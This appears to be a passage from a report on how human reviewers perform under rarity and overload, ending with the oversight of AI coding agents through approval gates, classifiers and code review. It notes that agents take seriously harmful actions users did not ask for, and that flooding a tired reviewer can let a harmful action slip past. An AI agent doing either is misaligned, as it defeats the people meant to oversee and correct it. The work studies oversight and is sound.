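Some experiments have reduced the low-prevalence effect or failed to find it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let observers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many observers had apparently pressed the usual key out of habit and noticed the mistake a moment later. Wolfe's group replied with harder baggage images, and observers still missed rare targets when they could correct themselves.

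Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest X-rays from 2 to 28 percent and found no significant effect on how well readers ranked abnormal images above normal ones. A shift in readers' threshold for calling an image abnormal would not change that ranking, so the result is compatible with readers missing more disease when it is rare.

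The most convincing evidence comes from professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the test cases, compared with 12 percent when they read the same cases in a session where half the cases had cancer.

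Pasternak and colleagues, however, found that orange inspectors missed about the same share of defective fruit as prevalence varied between 10 and 50 percent. In their equation, an exponent of 1 would mean no change, and they estimated 0.99. The rise from 7 to 16 percent in Wolfe's experiment, over the same range, would correspond to an exponent of about 0.5. Pasternak's team also mentions a similar null result from 1953.

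Both findings can be true. Even at the lowest prevalence, one orange in ten was defective, so defects were never rare. The inspectors didn't know how many to expect, and the proportion changed between batches that took only a few minutes to sort. The roller table also set the pace, so they had little chance to stop searching early. Only about 4 percent of the fruit they removed was sound, which suggests that most of their misses came from not seeing a defect in time, and that changing their threshold for rejecting fruit would hardly affect those misses. Pasternak and colleagues warn against relying too much on their estimates for theoretical questions such as this one.

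Faults at the end of a slaughter line are far rarer than that. Swedish inspection records offer only weak evidence that rare findings are recorded less consistently. *Can we use meat inspection data for animal health and welfare surveillance?* (Comin, Jonasson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most frequent findings in pigs were also the most consistently recorded across slaughterhouses. But one rare form of pneumonia was recorded just as consistently, and the least consistent findings were often badly defined, so rarity may have little to do with the inconsistency.

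If the laboratory figures did carry over, they would weaken the case for pre-sorting without overturning it. Suppose sorters cut the prevalence of faults from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the share of remaining faults that the final inspector misses rises from 16 to 30 percent as a result. Missed faults then fall from 1.6 percent of all items to 0.3 percent. That is a big improvement, but it is about fivefold, compared with tenfold if the inspector's miss rate had stayed the same.

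### Reviewers who read mostly harmless AI outputs

In the earlier example of AI agents, one transcript in 10,000 was harmful, and reviewers reading 300 a day came across one about every 33 days. With D = 3, a reviewer who tried only to minimise errors would set the threshold so high that they would catch only 6 percent of the harmful transcripts. Real reviewers would probably set a lower threshold, since Wolfe's observers adjusted theirs by less than the formula gives.

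Keeping the threshold at 1.5 would catch 93 percent of harmful transcripts, but it would also produce about 20 false alarms a day, and someone would have to investigate more than 600 of them for each harmful transcript found. This is worth doing only if a miss is around 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may well be that bad when the agent can delete hospital records, but a reviewer will find it hard to keep believing this after raising 600 false alarms in a row.

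Early quitting is probably a bigger problem in AI review than on a slaughter line. A poultry inspector can't send the next bird through sooner, but a transcript reviewer can skim one transcript and click to the next. The reviewer may also never learn of a miss unless someone plants test faults, and so has no reason to slow down. If reviewers approve AI-written code more often as they gain experience, that would fit this pattern.

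The decline over a shift may be milder, because transcripts are more varied than a moving pointer and readers can take a break when they like. Companies could measure this decline more cleanly than Ibanez and Toffel could. If they assign transcripts in random order, those read in the eighth hour are no better on average than those read in the first, and a finished transcript can't be tidied up while the reviewer is busy with another. A drop in justified flags per transcript would then have to come from the reviewer.

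Measuring how much reviewers catch is harder, because testing them on a batch with many harmful transcripts can overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. The airport screeners described earlier took a test of this kind, in which half the bags contained a bomb. Radiologists found 88 percent of cancers in a similar test but 70 percent in the clinic, where cancer was still far more common than one case in 10,000.

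## Review queues that receive more than they can clear

A slaughter line sets the inspector's pace, but most people who review documents, reports or accounts work from a queue. On a busy morning, the extra items can wait in the queue without anyone having to hurry. But the backlog keeps growing if arrivals permanently exceed review capacity, and delays become long well before arrivals reach that level.

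### A reviewer who clears ten items an hour

Suppose one reviewer clears an average of 10 items an hour. A queue still forms when arrivals average fewer than 10 an hour, because items arrive in bunches, some take longer than others, and the reviewer can't save idle time for the next rush. For nothing to wait at rates up to 10 an hour, items would have to arrive at even intervals and take exactly six minutes each.

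The simplest model assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ an hour, and that review times vary randomly (in an exponential distribution) around an average of 1/μ hours. One reviewer takes the items in order, and none leaves unreviewed. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. In the long run the queue must grow from n items to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back, which makes each queue length ρ times as likely as the one before. The average number of items in the system, including the one under review, works out at ρ/(1 − ρ). By Little's law, that number also equals the arrival rate times the average time an item spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives

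mean time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average items in the system | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |
| 12 | 100% | grows by 2 an hour | grows without end |

Raising arrivals from 9 an hour to 9.9 increases throughput by 10 percent but makes the mean time ten times as long. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean time would be 33 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour and about five hours at 9.9. If arrivals came in clusters, the mean time would be longer.

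These are also long-run averages. A queue that starts empty and receives 9.9 arrivals an hour needs something like 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to approach them. An office with almost no spare capacity can therefore appear to be keeping up for months.

If 12 items arrive an hour and the reviewer clears 10, the queue keeps growing. After a month of 160 working hours, 320 items are waiting, and a new item will wait 32 working hours for review. If arrivals then drop back to 9 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one item an hour and takes another 320 working hours to clear.

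### What gives way

No real queue grows forever. If nobody hires more reviewers, delays may lengthen until people stop submitting, or reviewers may spend less time on each item. Cutting the review time from six minutes to five would match the 12 arrivals an hour, but would leave no slack to clear the backlog from random rushes. Bringing the mean time back to one hour takes a capacity of 13 items an hour, or 4.6 minutes per item. The office could also review only nine of every 12 items and let the rest through, but then at least a quarter of the faults would escape.

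The standard for passing can fall even if reviewers don't rush, because they can clear more items by rejecting fewer. A rejection usually takes longer than an approval. Suppose an approval takes four minutes and a rejection, with written reasons, takes 12. A reviewer who rejects a quarter of the items averages six minutes per item and clears 10 an hour. One who rejects an eighth averages five minutes and clears 12 an hour.

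### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best natural experiment on time per item comes from the US Patent Office, where the examiners mentioned earlier get 10 to 15 percent fewer hours per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to test whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and matched them to about 9,000 examiners. A final decision can take several years, but the examiner spends an average of 19 hours on the application.

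Supervisors assign applications within a technical group mostly at random, so senior examiners shouldn't get easier ones. The researchers also compared each examiner's own decisions across grades, which controls for lasting differences in leniency between examiners. The table shows the allotted hours in a complex field and a simple one, and the change in the share of applications granted.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
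|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Overall, 68 percent of applications ended in a patent, so even the lower estimate of about ten points is large compared with the 32 percent that didn't.

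Examiners with less time also made fewer rejections for obviousness. Those rejections are especially slow to prepare, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step.

Foreign patent decisions suggest that the extra patents examiners granted after promotion were weaker than average, and not just good applications that junior examiners would have turned down. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the requirements are similar and the patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions that received US patents from promoted examiners were less likely to receive patents there. Foreign offices also make mistakes, and only some inventions go to all three offices, but few studies of review queues have any outside check on the decisions.

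Promotion changes supervision as well as hours. Partway through grade 13, examiners gain the right to sign some decisions without a senior colleague, which could also raise the grant rate. However, 6.6 points of the estimated 10.3-point increase appear before that step. Experience is harder to separate from promotion, and allowing for it cuts the estimate from 18.6 points to 10.3. The remaining increase doesn't look like an effect of seniority alone, because at any given grade the grant rate peaks after about five years of service and then falls.

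Patent practitioners attacked a later paper by the same researchers, which argued for giving examiners more time. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes a critic who thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. A writer at IPWatchdog objected that the paper takes a "bad patent" problem for granted, but called its conclusions about examination time "seemingly innocuous". These objections are about how much harm the extra patents do, and they don't include another explanation for why grants rise as examination hours fall.

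### Why hurried reviewers tend to approve

Frakes and Wasserman expected haste to push patent examiners towards granting, although it could also have caused wrongful rejections. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject has to grant the patent. Rejecting also takes more work than approving, which needs almost no justification. The examiner must write out the reasons for a rejection, and the applicant often replies, which takes more of the examiner's time. The office checks each examiner's output against a quota every two weeks and at the end of each quarter, so a slow rejection soon shows up in the figures.

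The two kinds of mistake also come to light differently. An applicant notices a wrong rejection at once and can argue or appeal. A wrongly granted patent may draw no complaint until its owner sues someone years later, or may never draw one.

The threshold formula from signal detection theory shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose one item in ten is faulty, D is 3 as before, and approving a faulty item does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The best threshold then misses 4 percent of the faulty items. But if every wrong rejection comes back to the reviewer and only one wrong approval in 50 does, a wrong approval harms the reviewer, on average, less than half as much as a wrong rejection. A reviewer who responded only to that personal harm would miss 32 percent of the faulty items.

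People who review code from AI agents are under similar pressure to approve it, since a colleague waiting for the code complains sooner than a user who runs into a hidden flaw. But deadlines favour whichever decision takes the least work, and in some queues that is rejection. A conference with a fixed number of places has to turn down most papers anyway, and a programmer can dismiss a report of a security flaw much faster than fix the flaw.

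### Papers that are quick to write and slow to judge

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets its standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 submissions.

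Overloaded review queues can delay good work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks because a fairly small share of authors send in many poor ones.

arXiv had already tried to reduce the load in other ways. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science directly. As The Decoder explains, it lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, so it now leans on outside peer review to filter them. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one.

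In May it added a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026), such as references to papers that don't exist or instructions the AI model left in the text. A moderator can often confirm such a fault in minutes, while a dense paper with a subtly wrong argument could take an expert hours. The ban doesn't shorten that work.

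On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter, not every author, and expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, though October is one day longer. Without the cap, the total might have risen further. All these figures measure volume or delay, so they don't show whether overloaded moderators let through a larger share of bad papers or turn away more good ones.

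A conference has less room for delay because it must decide on every paper by a fixed date. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, took submissions for its 2027 meeting until 2 November 2026 and is due to announce decisions on 1 February. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that the committee has 99 members and that the conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, or about eight per member. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time and limited each author to five submissions.

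STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, above the top of that range despite the limit. That is nearly 17 per member, though members can share the reading with outside reviewers. Nobody knows how many papers the limit kept out.

Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This can save a lot of time, because half an hour may be enough to see that the authors don't understand a proof that would take days to check. But a correct and important result could be rejected because it was presented badly. The committee hasn't made its decisions yet, so it is too early to judge them.

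At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, authors review one another's papers, so a submission from a qualified author adds to review capacity as well as to the workload. At the 2026 conference, about 20 percent of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

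For 2027, each author may appear on no more than 20 papers, and only one of those may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded 20 papers the year before, so the 20-paper limit could reduce the total only slightly. STOC's committee reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000.

ICLR's acceptance rates provide very little evidence about its reviewers, because the rates might have looked much the same if tired reviewers had begun to make more random decisions. Sending some papers to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions would measure how consistent those decisions are.

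### Security reports to the curl project

Some queues fill up with useful work. The free data-transfer program curl has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Stenberg (2026), its founder and lead developer, lists seven people on its security team. The team receives reports from outsiders who think they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Here the "faulty item" is a genuine vulnerability, and an escape is one that the team dismisses.

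During 2025 the team received so many worthless AI-generated reports that on 1 February 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how the reports improved from March. Almost all of them involved AI, but 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the surge in AI-generated reports. More of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

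Better reports increased the team's workload. By May, more than one arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team can close a worthless report once someone recognizes it, but for a real vulnerability someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. At those rates, the team had to do all of this more than once a week. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks and late evenings, wrote that he was working more than ever and that the backlog would grow unless the team kept up with new reports.

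Some of the decisions are close. In *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was "just a bug", which needs no advisory. There is no sign that his workload influenced him, but workload could influence a decision like this.

The team closed the queue for all of July 2026. Its members rested and caught up on neglected work, and Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected that people might save up their findings and send them in August. At the earlier rate, that would have meant more than 30 reports. But according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026, only seven arrived in the first week, and one was a real vulnerability. The rate was still low a week later.

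The quiet had ended by early October, when Stenberg reported in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. One was the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023, and it was severe enough that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks. It isn't clear whether anyone would have reported some of these flaws in July if the queue had been open. Stenberg wrote in August that he didn't yet know whether the pause had helped attackers, but he would be surprised if it had.

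The curl figures are unusually detailed, but they don't measure how often the team makes mistakes. The share of reports confirmed depends partly on who reviews them, just as the number of violations recorded at poultry plants depends partly on who inspects the birds.

### User reports and flagged accounts

AI companies and online platforms also have to review user complaints and accounts that their software flags for possible misuse. If a service has 10 million active accounts and flags one in 1,000 of them each day, it has 10,000 new accounts to review daily. A reviewer who checks 10 accounts an hour clears 80 in an eight-hour day, so the company needs 125 reviewers to keep up, and more to keep delays short.

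Unlike arXiv, the company controls part of what enters its review queue. It can halve the number of flagged accounts by making the software less sensitive, and the backlog will disappear without reviewers working faster. Accounts the software no longer flags also disappear from the statistics, even if they are dangerous.

The company can also put urgent cases first. Suppose again that one reviewer can clear 10 cases an hour and 12 arrive, three of them urgent. If the reviewer drops other work whenever an urgent case comes in, urgent cases are finished less than nine minutes after they arrive, on average. The reviewer then has time for only seven of the other nine cases that arrive each hour, so their backlog still grows by two an hour. The company could truthfully report an excellent response time for urgent cases while an account that someone had wrongly sorted as routine waited for months.

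The pressure on individual decisions resembles that at the Patent Office. A user whose account the company wrongly suspends will probably complain, while a user who keeps a dangerous account has good reason to stay quiet. Strict time limits for removing harmful material could instead push reviewers towards suspending doubtful accounts. In either case, the company can't tell careful decisions from careless ones by counting reports handled and accounts suspended. To estimate both kinds of error, it would need unhurried second checks of randomly chosen suspended and cleared accounts, like the veterinarian's checks in the poultry trial described earlier.

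## People who approve the actions and code of AI agents

A company can lift a wrongful account suspension, but it may be unable to recover data that an AI agent has deleted. Many agents that write software therefore stop and ask a person before they take a risky action. This arrangement, called an approval gate, can prevent damage only if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous request and is still reading the requests before approving them.

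### From proposal to approval

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, follows the usual steps. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes old branches of a program. Fixed rules allow some actions immediately, such as reading a file, which changes nothing. In manual mode, a person must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent waits for the answer and, if refused, must try something else or stop.

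Users can also give approval in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option means far fewer interruptions, but it also covers later actions that the user hasn't seen.

In newer versions, a model scores the actions before any person sees them. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to sort actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system, in which a second model replaces the human reviewer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. As a result, many users no longer see most approval requests.

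People still do much of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August and described developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. OpenAI reports that users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding tools, write in *Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. All three companies offer an automatic reviewer as the solution, so they have an interest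 in describing the problem this way.

The approval rate doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.9 percent. A user who refuses 3 percent at random has a lower approval rate, 97 percent, but lets through 97 percent of the dangerous requests. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer bad actions.

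Users refuse 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts on a task. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because the user knows what the task was supposed to achieve, and one reading covers many later actions. Most of the refused plans were probably unwelcome rather than dangerous, but the figure shows that users don't approve everything by reflex. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom said they would rather check in at key milestones.

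Reading an agent's plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python".

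In the escape formula, these rules lower the sampling rate because nobody looks at the commands they cover. Approval rates don't reflect this, since they count only the requests that a person was asked to accept or refuse.

### One dangerous command in a session

To measure what reviewers catch, someone has to plant a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

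The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. But in the March tests, this classifier blocked just 0.4 percent of ordinary actions.

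Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, and the drop is much steeper than the one Mackworth found in his volunteers over two hours. But testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the drop may be because the late group was less careful from the start.

Even early in the session, when testers had seen few requests, they missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests in their daily work, or not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably do better, though how much better is unknown. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, was about to make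 the classifier its default.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in manual mode, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This difference only weakly supports the experiment's result, because the sample excludes sessions that weren't flagged and users may prefer manual mode for riskier work.

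If real users caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, and a quarter of sessions showed them none, the gate would stop about 10 percent of dangerous commands overall. Counting the rules that users write for themselves would lower that share further.

### Experienced users watch instead of approving

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

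Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of attention, because the user can watch the direction of the whole task. However, an interruption can come too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone. The counts also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, since redirecting the agent over a matter of taste counts the same as stopping it from deleting a database.

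### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Code from an agent usually gets another check after the agent has finished, when a developer reviews its pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed such reviews on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months of 2025. It covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and who had written 11,429 reviews between them. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

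| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Comparing the two ends makes the trend look as large as possible. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Approval rose for 52 percent of reviewers and fell for 28 percent.

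Meanwhile, the typical wait for a pull request to be reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient towards everyone. However, developers may have started giving easier changes to agents and keeping harder ones for themselves, which would lower the approval rate for human-written code even if reviewers hadn't changed.

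Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: the agents earned more trust, reviewers had too much work, or reviewers became habituated.

The agents may have earned more trust, because the companies behind the four main ones all updated them during 2025. An update reaches every reviewer on the same date, so if updates were the cause, approval should rise with the date. Yu and colleagues found that it rose with each person's number of reviews instead. But each reviewer's count also rises over time, and a typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The code would then improve as the reviewer gained experience, and approving more of it would be the right response.

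The longer waits fit the workload explanation, since reviewers with a growing backlog have reasons to approve, as patent examiners do. But individual reviewers were hardly more likely to approve after a longer wait. The waiting time also includes hours when nobody was looking at the code. A reviewer may simply have left routine requests from agents until the next morning.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. They see this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. The trouble is that reviewers have little reason to comment on code they approve. Suppose approvals contained no line comments at all. In the first tenth, the other 72.1 percent of reviews would then have averaged 1.40 comments each. If reviewers kept writing 1.40 comments in every review that wasn't an approval, the overall average in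 the last tenth would be

0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81

The observed average was 0.79. Real approvals contain some comments, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the rise in approvals alone could explain much of the 22 percent drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people read less carefully.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no measure of code quality, and none of the three explanations can be settled without one. If the share of sound pull requests rose by 15 points, reviewers who were just as careful as before would produce the approval figures the study found. Violation records at poultry plants have the same defect, and the same remedy would work here. An independent developer could re-examine a random sample of early and late approvals without knowing which were which.

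### Defects that pass the tests

The most common worry in the *Hedwig* survey, named by 13 of the 21 users, was subtle bugs that pass review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens by planting such bugs. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks in Python. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied tests, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the less obvious requirements. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

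Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they were sure would therefore have caught few of the bad approvals.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the ones they got wrong. The longer time includes fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the defects they missed. On the tasks they got right, they weren't typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent on the ones they got wrong. They were probably reading or thinking, which an employer who judged reviewers by keyboard activity would have mistaken for idleness.

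Many of those who missed the defect had checked the code, but with generic tests that couldn't expose it. Some saw evidence of the defect and misread it. In the fuller search formula, these misses reflect the ceiling on detection, and extra time does little to prevent them. Skill matters more. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

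Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described habituation: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled checking more after finding a made-up citation. The experiment tested whether a visible failure has a lasting effect. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large but rests on very few people, and across all tasks participants did about as well after a visible failure (40 percent) as before one (39 percent).

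Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped participants more. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. Practice could account for some of that gain.

These detection rates may not hold in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks. In this experiment, four of every six tasks began with faulty code, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, which suggests that the 39 percent detection rate is too high an estimate for daily work. On the other hand, developers know their own projects better than a task they have just been given, which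 could raise the rate.

### Sending fewer requests to the reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, sending them every action might stop fewer harmful ones than sending only a selection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect. Turan collected 125 possible actions of a coding agent, mostly hard cases, and labelled 83 of them as needing either a person's approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a chosen threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

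The reviewer in the model is a formula. Let ℓ be the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and C the reviewer's capacity. The chance of recognising a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50 requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 80 percent at the 60th and 20 percent at the 90th, where it stays.

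A low threshold sends the reviewer many harmless actions, which use up attention before later dangerous ones arrive, but raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run unchecked. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, Turan found the best result when 72 percent of actions were sent to the reviewer. At that level, 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 percent when all actions were sent. For reviewers with a capacity of 10 or 25, the best share was 64 percent.

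The result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The table compares estimates for three kinds of reviewer with different fatigue curves. It assumes that the scoring model lets 5 percent of dangerous actions run unchecked when it sends 90 of the 125 actions to a person, and that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence. The last reviewer roughly follows Anthropic's test, with a 17 percent detection rate for the first 50 requests and 5 percent afterwards.

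| Reviewer | Danger that gets through, 72% sent | Danger that gets through, all sent |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve, falling to 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Same curve, but never below 90% | 9% | 6% |
| 17% at first, then 5% | 89% | 90% |

Sending everything for review is better if the reviewer tires only a little. The choice hardly matters for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, because they miss most of the danger even when fresh. Turan's argument applies best to people who start out careful and then decline sharply, but how much real reviewers decline is still uncertain. He describes the curve as a modelling result and calls for a study of people to replace it.

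To test whether reviewers agree about risk, Turan also simulated the judges, using a language model to play three of them, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic judge called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. This simulation can't establish how much real developers disagree, but a company must decide what counts as dangerous before it can measure what its reviewers miss.

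The set of actions also differs from ordinary traffic in that two-thirds of it is dangerous, so even perfect selection of what to review could spare the reviewer only a third of the requests. In normal use nearly all requests are harmless, and good selection could spare the reviewer almost all of them. How much review this spares depends on how well the system can tell its doubtful cases from its safe ones. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

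High volume can also be exploited deliberately by anyone who wants a harmful action to slip past a tired reviewer.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than the people responsible for them can intervene. Those people are still formally in charge but no longer control much. *Flow-by-Flow* describes the same condition without using the term. It argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material stays above reviewers' capacity, and that organisations should therefore limit how much enters the queue.

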